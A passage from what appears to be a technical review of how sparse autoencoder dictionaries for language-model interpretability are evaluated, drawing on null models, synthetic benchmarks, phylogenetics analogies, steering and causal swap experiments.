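Two other measures have worse problems. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has confused two things, such as profession and gender, and tests whether deleting the features linked to gender removes the confusion. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features most useful for recognising one profession and checks whether classifiers for other professions still work. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better.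 On artificial data, a perfect dictionary also scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal at its usual setting. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

Small improvements are hard to detect with any of the measures. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka type with three seeds each. The variants differed by more than chance would explain on only seven of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who trains each variant once may therefore report one as the best only because of its seed.

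Chanin also ran a null model that is stricter than the frozen baselines because neither the encoder nor the decoder was trained. This model was a public Gemma dictionary with random weights and a threshold set to keep the same number of features active. Another version kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder, so that each feature had another feature's direction.

| Measure | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
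|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 5 features | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Probing with more tasks, 5 features | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Auto-interpretation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shuffled dictionary would be useless for steering, because amplifying its "French" feature would add an unrelated direction. Yet it scores no worse on the first three measures. An auditor who wants to steer with a feature therefore can't infer anything about its direction from a good probing or auto-interpretation score.

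Complete randomness lowers every score, so the measures can be used to detect a dictionary that has learned nothing. But random weights still score 0.69 for interpretability and about 0.75 for probing, which would seem respectable without the original dictionary's scores for comparison. With thousands of random features to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept. The two measures that Chanin advises against are among the three that change most when the decoder is shuffled, so a measure can pass this null test and still rank trained dictionaries badly.

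## Are the right features found when the answer is known?

Besides using null models, researchers can run a method on data with a known answer and check whether it finds that answer. Systematists had trouble getting such data because nobody watched the orders of mammals separate, so they could compare an estimated tree only with other estimated trees. They eventually created their own lineages with known histories, first by drawing animals and later by breeding viruses.

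### Imaginary animals with a hidden ancestry

Joseph Camin, Sokal's co-author on the first parsimony algorithm, invented a group of animals called the Caminalcules. He traced each new drawing from an earlier one and changed only the traits he chose, so the descendant inherited all the others. He created 29 living species and 48 fossils this way. He told Sokal the true tree in 1970, but Sokal restricted access to it even within his own project and did not study it closely until 1981.

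Sokal (1983), in *A Phylogenetic Analysis of the Caminalcules. I. The Data Base*, published Camin's tree alongside an average-linkage clustering of the living species. The clustering gave five groups, which he labeled A, B, C, DE and F, and each matched a real branch of the tree. At the next level up, it joined A, B and F into one large group. These three cannot form a complete branch, because the order of the five groups in Camin's tree is F, B, DE, C, A. Sokal left the cladistic estimates to a later paper in the series.

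The five correct groups also depended on Sokal's choice to cluster by correlation. Clustering by distance gave substantially different groups, and he chose correlation because it agreed better with the groups that taxonomists had made by eye. Camin had drawn the animals to study taxonomists' judgement, and he never wrote down his rules. He may have drawn the kind of groups that a taxonomist would expect to see. Sokal did check the animals against 19 published datasets, and found them within the normal range on the measures he used, such as how often a trait arose twice or was lost again.

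### Splitting viruses in the laboratory

In 1992 David Hillis and colleagues used real evolution instead of an artist. They grew bacteriophage T7, a virus that infects bacteria, with a chemical that causes mutations, and split the lines at planned points. They then mapped where certain enzymes cut the final viruses' DNA and applied five tree-building methods to these maps. All five, including average linkage and parsimony, recovered the true branching order.

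Critics, including the philosopher Elliott Sober, questioned how much this proved, since a test that every method passes may be an easy one. One problem was that the tree was symmetric and fairly even, so it could not reveal the errors average linkage makes when rates are unequal.

In *Exploring tree-building methods and distinct molecular data*, Sousa, Zé-Zé and colleagues (2008) bred T7 along a harder tree, with 14 final lines, a less symmetric shape and branches of very different lengths. They sequenced 4,824 DNA bases from each line. They also simulated evolution along the same tree 100 times, using rates of change estimated from the real viruses.

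| Method | Tree from the real sequences | Correct trees in 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Average linkage | Correct | 4 |
| Neighbour joining, another distance method | 2 of 11 inner branches wrong | 43 |
| Parsimony | 2 of 11 inner branches wrong | 30 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2 of 11 inner branches wrong | 54 |

Average linkage was the only one of the four methods to get the real tree right, although a statistical test rejected its assumption that all lines had changed at the same rate. In the simulations it was by far the worst. It may have got the real tree right by chance, or the simulations may have left out something that favoured it. The simulations did leave something out, because the other three methods all misplaced the same branch on the real data and never misplaced it in the simulations.

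We learn little about a method from one correct answer on one known history. A simulation can also miss a difficulty in the real process, even when its settings come from real data. Both warnings apply to dictionaries, because most of the known answers used to test them come from simulations.

### Three thousand known directions

Korznikov and colleagues, who used frozen dictionaries as a null model for real activations, also built artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them together, each with a strength near 1. This test had 32 directions per dimension, which is closer to the proportions of real dictionaries than the two or so that earlier synthetic tests typically used.

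The SAEs had the correct width (3,200) and target L0 (20), which nobody knows for a real network. In one version of the test, all the directions were equally frequent, and in the other, their frequencies ranged from about 6% of activations down to three in a million. The table shows how many known directions had a close match in the dictionary.

| Type of SAE | Equal frequencies | Uneven frequencies |
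|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three dictionary types that failed when frequencies were equal still had an explained variance of about 0.67. When frequencies were uneven, all four types reached 0.71, so a researcher who saw only explained variance could not have told the dictionary that found 43% of the directions from those that found 7%.

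Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active features leaves training less room to find alternatives. This may be right, but no one could have relied on this explanation beforehand. The artificial activations contained 20 directions on average, and often 16 or 24. BatchTopK, which also fixes only an average, seems a better match for such data, but it recovered only three directions.

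### Rebuilding activations from the wrong directions

With uneven frequencies, the reason for the high scores is mostly that a few directions do most of the work. Given the range that Korznikov and colleagues used, one can calculate how much of the total activity comes from the most frequent ones:

```
share of activity from the most frequent fraction q  ≈  1 − 10^(−4.3q)

q = 7%:  50%        q = 9%:  59%        q = 43%:  99%
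```

The SAEs found almost exclusively the most frequent directions. The most frequent 9% of directions produce more than half the activity, and a dictionary that contains them can use its remaining features to approximate the rest.

Equal frequencies need another explanation, since no small group of directions dominates. The main reason is that 3,200 directions are a great many for 100 dimensions. Suppose someone tries to rebuild an activation from 3,200 random directions that have nothing to do with the true ones. The best of them will have a cosine of about 0.35 with the activation, and using it accounts for 0.35², or 12%, of the squared length. The best direction for what remains removes about 12% of that, and so on. After 20 steps, the share left over is

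```
0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.08
```

A long enough search could thus rebuild 92% of the activation with a completely wrong dictionary. An SAE cannot search this way because its encoder chooses all the features in one step, but training fits its directions to the data. An explained variance of 0.67 is therefore not evidence that those directions are the true ones.

### A larger synthetic benchmark

Language has structure that independent random directions lack, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations with more of this structure. Of the 16,384 known features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and features with the same parent can't be active together. Some features tend to occur together, and a few are far more frequent than the rest.

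The researchers trained five types of SAE with 4,096 features each. This was fewer than the number of true features, as is also the case for language models' dictionaries, though the true number there is unknown. They scored each dictionary feature as a detector of the known feature it most resembled. The Matryoshka type did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the information was easy to read from the activations, but the SAEs failed to extract all of it.

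Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost nothing in Korznikov and colleagues' simpler test, at least when all features were equally frequent. One likely reason for the difference is interference. Measuring an activation along one known direction also picks up a little of every other active direction. If k directions are active at strength 1 in n dimensions, this error is typically about √(k/n).

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
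|---|---|---|
| Known directions | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Active on average | 20 | 34 |
| Typical interference | 0.45 | 0.21 |

With an error of 0.45, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive directions would give a reading of 1 or more by chance, twice the number that are active. With an error of 0.21, almost none would. For Gemma-2-2B, 200 active features in 2,304 dimensions would give an error of 0.29, between those in the two tests, but this assumes that the features are equally strong and relies on an estimated L0. Similarly, Shi and colleagues point out that two mathematical limits on reading features back can seem to conflict when they only assume different decoders, feature distributions or permitted errors.

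The benchmark also shows that a more powerful encoder can make recovery worse. The matching-pursuit SAE picks one feature at a time, always the best for what is left of the activation, much like the patient search above. It had the highest explained variance of the five types but recovered the known features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions holding the same features from 1,536 to 256, which made the features overlap more. As expected, the other types' explained variance fell, but matching pursuit's rose while its recovery got worse.

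The calculation with unrelated directions suggests why. With 4,096 such directions and 25 steps, the search would rebuild about 19% of an activation in 1,536 dimensions but 72% in 256. The more crowded the space, the better a searching encoder can rebuild activations without the true features. This supports the early worry of Bricken and colleagues that a stronger method might find things the network itself could not use.

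### Using the known answer to test the tests

When the true features are known, researchers can also check which standard measures are reliable. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this benchmark and compared their scores with how well they had recovered the features. Sparse probing scores tracked recovery reasonably well, with rank correlations of up to 0.87 when the classifier could use 16 features. But nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 at detecting single known features, while the average cosine between its directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A researcher who saw only the probing scores could wrongly conclude that all the dictionaries were nearly perfect.

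At its usual setting, targeted probe perturbation, one of the two measures Chanin advises against, had a correlation of −0.03 with the accuracy of the directions. Synthetic data can't be used to test auto-interpretation, the measure people find most persuasive, because the artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

### What a synthetic success assumes

The researchers constructed every activation in these tests as a sparse sum of fixed directions. The tests can show whether an SAE finds such directions when they exist. Whether a language model has them is the point in dispute, and the tests don't address it, so even a perfect score would not be evidence for the atomic theory.

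Failure on such a test is more informative than success. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso seem right to call their benchmark a minimum requirement, since a method that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work when they may not. They also argue that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training rather than the hypothesis about directions, but this goes further than their results allow. The results show that poor SAEs would be enough to cause the problems seen in language models, but leave open whether the hypothesis is also wrong.

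The benchmark reproduces several findings from real models, such as Matryoshka SAEs learning good features despite poor reconstruction, and simple classifiers beating SAEs at detection. This makes it more credible, as the 19 datasets did for the Caminalcules. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know how many features to include, how strongly to correlate them or how deep to make the trees, and that real networks may contain something nobody has thought to model. The benchmark also leaves out curved arrangements like those Bhalla and colleagues found for days and years, so a dictionary could pass the benchmark and still cut such a curve into arbitrary pieces.

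### Networks that play board games

With a trained network, researchers don't have to invent the activations, and in a few cases they have a good idea of what the network must represent. In 2024 the favourite examples were networks trained on board games. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two eight-layer networks, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. Both networks received only lists of moves. The chess network still chose legal moves 99.8% of the time, and simple linear classifiers could read the position of the pieces from its activations, so it almost certainly kept track of the board.

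Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and compared their features with a list of facts about the board. The chess list had 768 basic facts, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, plus strategic facts such as pins. They used two measures. For coverage, they found the feature that best detected each fact and averaged the F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they collected every feature that was right at least 95% of the time about some fact and used these features together to fill in the board in 1,000 new games.

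Coverage and reconstruction can disagree, which matters when asking whose categories a dictionary contains. Suppose two features each detect a different half of the positions with a knight on f3, without false alarms. The best single feature then has an F1 of 0.67, so coverage is mediocre, but the two together reconstruct that part of the board perfectly. The dictionary has all the information about whether a knight is on f3 but divides it differently from the list.

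Some features fitted the list very well. One detected a knight on f3 belonging to the player about to move, and another detected a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Many others reflected only surface details, such as particular tokens in the move sequence. Karvonen and colleagues warn that both measures depend on researchers' preconceptions. In Othello, for example, researchers first looked for black and white discs and needed a non-linear classifier to find them. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear classifier worked if it sorted discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move. A dictionary that had found the network's own variables would therefore have scored poorly against a list of black and white squares.

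These networks were trained on a real task, which makes them better evidence than artificial activations. But a board has a fixed set of squares that all matter on every move, while a language model deals with countless subjects, only a few at a time. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that dictionary features were far denser in an Othello network than in language models. In some late layers, the average number of active features was close to 128, the number of dimensions. An SAE may therefore do badly on Othello because the data suits it unusually poorly, and doing well there would not show that it can find rare concepts among a large number of them.

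### Formal languages and compiled programs

A formal language has exact rules, so one can work out what information a network needs to follow them. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) used three such languages: strings of matched brackets of two kinds, arithmetic expressions, and a fragment of English with only subjects, verbs and objects. Transformers with two blocks and 128 dimensions learned to produce valid strings more than 99% of the time. SAEs trained on their activations often found readable features, but the results depended heavily on the training settings, and some features had no effect on the output.

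The grammar's rules determine what information a network needs, but not how the network stores it. After "( [ ]", the only closing bracket allowed is the round one, so the network must have some trace of the open round bracket. It could store the kind of bracket and the depth separately, use one variable for "round bracket at depth one", or compute the answer from the earlier tokens when needed. A good match between a dictionary feature and a grammar rule therefore shows that the SAE found the information, but not that the network divides it up in the same way.

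Compiled transformers remove that uncertainty. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the network's variables are the program's variables. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) applied an SAE-based method to four such networks, which reversed lists, counted tokens or sorted tokens. The method got a perfect score at identifying the attention components that took part in each program.

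This result is limited evidence because the method only had to identify which parts of the network performed the computation, which is easier than finding the variables inside them, and the sequences were at most six tokens long. More importantly, the compiler gives every variable its own perpendicular set of dimensions, aligned with the entries of the activation. Nothing is in superposition, so the result doesn't test the problem SAEs were designed to solve. *Tracr* warns that findings on compiled models may not hold for trained ones.

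Later researchers tried to make such networks more realistic. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a collection of 86 programs with matching transformers. The collection's makers trained a smaller network until interventions on it had the same effects as interventions on the original, rather than simply compressing the compiled weights. The resulting weights look more like learned ones and have a known causal structure, which is close to what a fair test of dictionaries would need. The programs are still tiny, however, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the collection suited to finding circuits but not directly applicable to SAEs.

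### A supervised dictionary as the standard

The closest thing to a known answer in an ordinary language model comes from a name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier experiments had already identified the attention heads responsible. Some detect which name occurs twice and where it appears, and others exclude that name and copy the remaining one.

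Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used this knowledge to build a dictionary without an SAE. They described each sentence by three attributes, which are the name to be copied, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The direction for "the name to be copied is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. An activation is then approximately

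```
overall average + name to copy + repeated name + order
```

Suppose one entry of the activation averages 4 over all sentences and 7 when the name to copy is Mary. The entry for "Mary" is the difference, 3. If the entries for "John is repeated" and "Mary comes first" are −1.5 and 0.5, the dictionary predicts 4 + 3 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 6 for a sentence with all three attributes. To change Mary to Mike, whose entry is 1, we subtract 3 and add 1. With enough data, an attribute that no linear readout could detect gets a direction of zero, so the method doesn't create directions for arbitrary labels.

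This standard was tested on the network itself, unlike the list of chess pieces. Makelov and colleagues replaced the activations of the relevant heads with the dictionary's reconstruction and checked whether GPT-2 still preferred the right name. They also kept only what the reconstruction missed and checked whether the preference disappeared. Finally, they edited single attributes and checked whether the output changed accordingly. The supervised dictionaries did well on all three tests.

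They then put SAEs through the same tests, which did not require an SAE to contain the same directions as the supervised dictionary. In one test, the experimenter could swap the few features that contributed most, whatever their labels, and in another, only features with a relevant description. SAEs trained on sentences from the task and SAEs trained on general web text both contained readable features for the task. Among those trained on sentences from the task, some SAEs of newer types, such as TopK, allowed edits about as precise as the supervised dictionary's.

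This is probably the best evidence so far that an SAE can find usable variables in a trained language model without being told what they are. But the strongest result comes from dictionaries trained on one kind of sentence, where only a few things vary, while auditors mostly use dictionaries trained on general text. The SAEs also tended to split what seemed to be a single concept into many features, so the edits could succeed even without one feature for each variable.

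The standard itself can also be questioned. Makelov and colleagues found that the choice of attributes mattered a great deal. They tried other sets, and a more flexible one approximated the original features in different coordinates. This supports their choice but doesn't prove it unique. It resembles the example of p and q, where two descriptions predicted every result equally well.

Building such a standard takes considerable work for each task, because someone first has to establish which attributes the network uses. Nobody can build one for a behaviour they don't suspect, and finding unsuspected behaviours is the main reason an auditor would want an unsupervised dictionary.

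## Does the network compute with the features?

An unsupervised dictionary has no list of correct features to check against, but researchers can test its features by experiment. If a feature is one of the model's variables, changing it should change what later layers compute in the way the feature's meaning predicts. An equally large change in another direction should not have the same effect. For example, raising a "French" feature in the middle of an English sentence should make French words more likely without affecting the model's arithmetic.

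Joshi and colleagues sort such evidence by a scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, using refusals of harmful requests as their example. If activity in a layer predicts refusal, that shows only that refusal can be read from the layer. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the layer influences refusal on the prompts tested, but it may not be the refusal mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new kinds of attack. The most demanding claim is about a single case, for instance that a certain change would have made the model refuse a prompt it answered.

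### Steering

Steering is the easiest of these experiments to run and also the easiest to pass. Suppose that a later layer reads a variable along the direction v, and that a dictionary feature points along u, 60 degrees away from it:

```
u   = 0.5·v + 0.87·w        (w is perpendicular to v)
2·u = v + 1.73·w
```

Pushing two units along u moves the variable exactly as far as pushing one unit along v. The only error is the extra 1.73 units along w. Someone who checks only whether the text turned French will miss this error unless the movement along w has a noticeable effect.

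The effect of steering a feature also depends on how strongly it is steered. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, note that researchers usually validate a label by steering at one typical strength. They studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, that activated most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature lowered that share, which reached zero at the highest strength. At half that strength, the answers sounded like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority were fully coherent. Suppressing a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B had a clearer effect, replacing the disclaimer with a collective "we".

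Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label described when the feature was active, not what the direction does. That seems right for strong pushes. But they added 500 to 1,000 units to activations with an average length of about 1,577, so we may learn more from the philosopher about unusual activations than about the feature's normal role. They also found that the usual detectors of broken text, which look for loops and abnormal length, did not flag some outputs whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

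### Why the best direction for reading may not be best for changing

Two variables stored along overlapping directions need different directions for reading and for changing. Let the activation be the sum of two variables:

```
x = z₁·(1, 0) + z₂·(0.6, 0.8)

to change z₁ alone, add        (1, 0)
to read z₁ alone, measure along (1, −0.75)

z₁ = 2, z₂ = 1:   x = (2.6, 0.8)
                  2.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 2
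```

Measuring along (1, 0) would give 2.6, because it picks up some of z₂. Steering along the reading direction, by adding (1, −0.75), would raise z₁ by 1.56 but also lower z₂ by 0.94. An SAE has separate weights for measuring and steering, in its encoder and its decoder. A classifier trained to detect a concept has only a reading direction, which may not steer well even if the classifier is accurate.

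Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this the predict/control discrepancy and suggest another way it could arise. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's information to the current token's activation. Toxic content then has two directions, one for the current word and one for the previous word. A classifier trained on activations at a harmless final word would learn only the previous-word direction. It might detect toxicity perfectly even if the model's prediction of the next word depended mostly on the current-word direction. They describe the example as speculative, but it is reasonable to expect because attention layers copy information between tokens.

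A concept can be present in an activation even when steering with it has no effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared 24 families of concepts in five models. Steering worked best where the concept's direction lined up with the weights that turn activations into words, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Some concepts could be read from early layers but steered only in late ones. The network may still use the early directions, because a middle layer can use a variable for something other than choosing the next word.

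Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar division in the Gemma-2 models between input features, which respond to particular tokens, and output features, which make particular tokens more likely. Dictionary features in early layers were mostly input features, and those in late layers were mostly output features. Few features were both, and many in the middle layers were neither.

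In one of their examples, a feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it did not make the model write "primary", so it scored almost zero as an output feature. At high strength, it made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". This is roughly the effect to expect if the feature means "this token is 'primary'". A researcher who expects every feature to promote its own label would therefore reject some good candidates for model variables.

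Choosing features by their effect on the output helps with practical steering. In the 500-concept evaluation where prompting beat SAE steering, prompting scored about 1.07, and SAEs scored 0.19 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and 0.14 at another. Arad and colleagues reached 0.55 and 0.47 after removing the features with the weakest effect on the output. But their setup already scored 0.29 and 0.39 without this filter, so the choice of features explains only part of the gain.

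### Removing features

Researchers can also set a feature to zero to test whether the network needs it. A clear effect is informative only if other removals of the same size have less effect, and even then it may be misleading. In the dictionaries that Delisle and Tan studied, removing one of two features that cancelled each other did great damage because the other feature, no longer cancelled, introduced an error.

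The network may also use a feature even if suppressing it has no effect, because other features may be able to do the same job. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three nearly perpendicular features in Qwen3, with labels about the philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three replaced the contents with placeholder text, although none of the labels concerns cooking or tyres.

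Three features together change the activation more than one does, so the researchers also tested random directions that distorted it by the same amount. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 outputs with the three features but in only 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The feature directions therefore affect the network differently from random ones. This supports the view that the network computes with them, but it also counts against their labels, which gave no hint of the damage.

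### Features that match but never switch on

A dictionary feature can point in the right direction and still have no effect when it should have one. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a tiny network that compresses 32 quantities into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two TopK dictionaries of 128 features, a good one with 4 active at a time and a deliberately poor one with 13. Bal matched each of the 22 quantities to the dictionary feature with the nearest direction, then tested whether the feature switched on when the quantity was present, whether removing it lowered the network's output for that quantity, and whether forcing it on raised that output.

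In the good dictionary, every quantity had a matching feature with a cosine of at least 0.9. Removing that feature typically changed the intended output about 134 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. But 2 of the 22 matches never switched on, though both had cosines above 0.999. In the poor dictionary, 18 quantities had a match that met the 0.9 threshold, and 3 of those matches never switched on.

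The paper's abstract puts the share of passing features that were idle much higher, at up to 77%. That figure comes from an earlier run of the poor dictionary, in which 17 of all 22 matched features never switched on. But dictionaries trained with that setting had good matches for only about one quantity in nine, so most of the 17 had not passed.

All five idle matches in the later run have the same cause. The network stored some pairs of quantities in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The dictionary learned one feature for each pair, and since features can't have negative strengths, it switched on for only one of the two quantities. Bal's matching ignored the sign, as is common, so the feature counted as a nearly perfect match for both. Someone who monitored that feature would never detect the other quantity. But pushing the feature below zero by hand raised the other quantity,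 with 143 to 310 times as much effect on its output as on the other outputs.

A comparison that kept the sign would have caught all five cases, so the audit is mostly a warning about how people score matches. It is also a good reason to check whether a feature switches on before running any demanding experiment. Bal also tried the method with 83 concepts on a public dictionary for GPT-2. Only 7 had a match, even at a much looser threshold. One of those matches was idle, but 7 is too few to estimate a rate.

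### Swapping values between inputs

A stricter experiment takes the value of a proposed variable from one input and puts it into another. Consider a multiple-choice question about the colour of a box, where the right answer is D. In a second version the colours are in a different order, and the right answer is B. If a direction u, of length one, holds the position of the right answer, one can run both versions and change only that part of the first activation:

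```
x_new = x_D + (u·x_B − u·x_D)·u
```

The network should now answer B. The swap uses only values that the network produces, and the researcher has to predict a particular answer rather than just some change. An almost-right direction does worse here than in steering. If the two activations differ only along v and u is 60 degrees away from it, the swap moves the variable only a quarter of the way (0.5 × 0.5), and the researcher can't make up for this by scaling up the change.

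*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) turned swaps of this kind into a standard benchmark covering arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, school science and the name-completion task. The private test set for name completion uses names and objects absent from the public data, to test whether results generalise. SAE features were no better than individual neurons at isolating the variables. The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn directions, adjusting the directions until swaps have the predicted effect.

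This result counts seriously against the usual dictionaries, because they were supposed to improve on neurons. The comparison with DAS is less telling, because DAS is trained on nearly the same thing that the benchmark measures, while an SAE is trained without labels or the network's output. DAS also needs someone to propose the variable first, as a supervised dictionary does.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that more flexible methods, which use non-linear functions of the activation, locate variables substantially better. But a flexible enough function could itself compute the variable from other information in the activation, and a successful swap would then be due partly to the function and partly to the network.

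### Days of the week on a circle

The most persuasive swaps involve a variable that no single direction could represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped SAE features by the similarity of their directions and looked at what each group reconstructed together. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model.

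A flat pattern isn't always a two-dimensional feature. Latitude and longitude fill a plane, but they are two separate quantities if they vary independently. Dog breeds need several dimensions, but only because each breed has its own direction and no two occur together. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it in either of these ways. Real data fit this definition only approximately, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by how closely they fit it. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

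To see whether a network computes with the circle, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of 49 right and Llama 29. With months, they got 125 and 143 of 144. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle, while setting everything outside the plane to its average. If Monday is at angle zero, the places are

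```
Monday   (1, 0)
Tuesday  (0.62, 0.78)
Sunday   (0.62, −0.78)
```

In the early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with the one from the other prompt, so the plane alone carried nearly all the information about the starting day that the later layers used.

They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle that no ordinary prompt would produce, and Mistral's answer depended mostly on the angle. Changing only the first coordinate from Monday's value to Tuesday's would therefore leave the answer unchanged, because (0.62, 0) is still at Monday's angle. This means that the unit of computation for this task is a plane, and that it is a mistake to look for a single dictionary feature that represents "Tuesday". Few other features have been tested for whether they predict a model's behavior on such unfamiliar activations.

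The dictionary contributed to the success of the swaps. At layer 8 of Mistral, the researchers compared a plane found by grouping SAE features with one fitted directly to activations from the weekday prompts. They measured the network's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative number means a more successful swap.

| Plane from layer 8 | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
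|---|---|---|
| Fitted to weekday prompts | −2.58 | 0.03 |
| Found with the SAE | −2.01 | −2.32 |

The SAE's plane did slightly worse than the fitted plane at its own layer but still worked two layers earlier, where the fitted plane failed completely. Engels and colleagues cautiously take this as a sign that the SAE had found something closer to the real feature. They needed labelled prompts to locate each day on the SAE's plane, but not to find the plane itself.

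GPT-2 also has the circle, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, and guessing would get about 7. So a circle in the activations doesn't imply that the network can do arithmetic with it. Engels and colleagues say they don't know why they found so few readable features of this kind. Such features may be rare, most may have more than two dimensions, or the method may miss them.

### Whether networks respond more to dictionary directions

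The experiments so far depend on someone's idea of what a feature means. Another approach uses no labels and measures how the network responds when its activations are pushed in many directions. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, an interim report from Apollo Research, Stefan Heimersheim predicted that networks would barely respond to small pushes in random directions and would react sooner to pushes along real features. The prediction is based on superposition, in which overlapping features interfere slightly with one another, so a network that computes with them has to suppress small disturbances while letting real signals through.

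Results for dictionary features have been mixed. Lee and Heimersheim, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that features from sparser SAEs (those with a lower L0) influenced the output more. *Finding features in transformers*, a preliminary report on three models, compared SAE directions with contrastive ones, which are differences between average activations for matched prompts, such as English and Mandarin versions of the same sentences. The models responded to much smaller pushes along the contrastive directions. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones, which the report treats as evidence that they are not the model's features.

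A later study with a more refined measure came out in favour of the SAE. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* compares pushes along single directions with pushes along mixtures of two. If the network responds to a and b in particular, an equal mixture should need a larger push, because it lines up with neither. The study models the response to a push with parts a and b as depending on

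```
|a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ        (each part scaled so that 1 is just enough on its own)

size of equal mixture that is just enough = √2 / 2^(1/p)
p = 2:  1          p = 2.28:  1.04          p very large:  1.41
```

At p = 2, the network responds equally to a mixture of directions and to each direction alone. Such a response can't favour more directions than the activation has dimensions, so superposition requires p above 2. The last column follows from the formula.

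| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Average p | Extra push needed for a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 6% |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 4% |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 0.5% |

The two reports are compatible, because a network may need as large a push along an SAE direction as along a random one and still respond less to mixtures of SAE directions. The difference in p is statistically clear and good evidence that SAE directions are not arbitrary to the network, since principal components come from the same kind of activations and show no such effect.

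But 4% is a small preference. In a toy network with known features, p fell towards 2 as the tested directions turned away from the true ones, so the low value may mean that SAE directions are only roughly right. The study also tested only the 33 most active SAE features from a dictionary of 16,000, at layer 2 of one model. These may not represent the rare features, which vary most between dictionaries. A high p isn't enough to identify a feature either, because a search for directions with the highest p found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

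### Training on more than one layer's activations

An SAE's training never takes into account what the network does with an activation, and several newer methods add some of that information.

| Method | How it works | Objection it answers | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Predicts a layer's output from its input, using sparse features | Some directions inside a layer are unused by-products | A sum of simple features can stand in for the layer |
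| Crosscoder | Rebuilds the activations of several layers from one set of features | Separate dictionaries list the same feature again at each layer | A feature stays the same across layers |
| End-to-end SAE | Learns to keep the network's final output unchanged | A dictionary can describe patterns that have no effect | The same output implies the same computation |
| Attribution graph | Traces how features contribute to later features and to the output | A list of features doesn't explain how they work together | The stand-in features interact as the network's own parts do |

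A transcoder for the small layer that approximates x² only has to predict the layer's output, so it would not have to describe the ten neurons and would leave out the nine directions that don't affect the output. It could still learn a pattern in the data that the network doesn't use. If inputs lie on a curve and a layer only rotates them, a transcoder can use one feature for each stretch of the curve. A crosscoder could learn the same stretches, since the curve is present both before and after the rotation.

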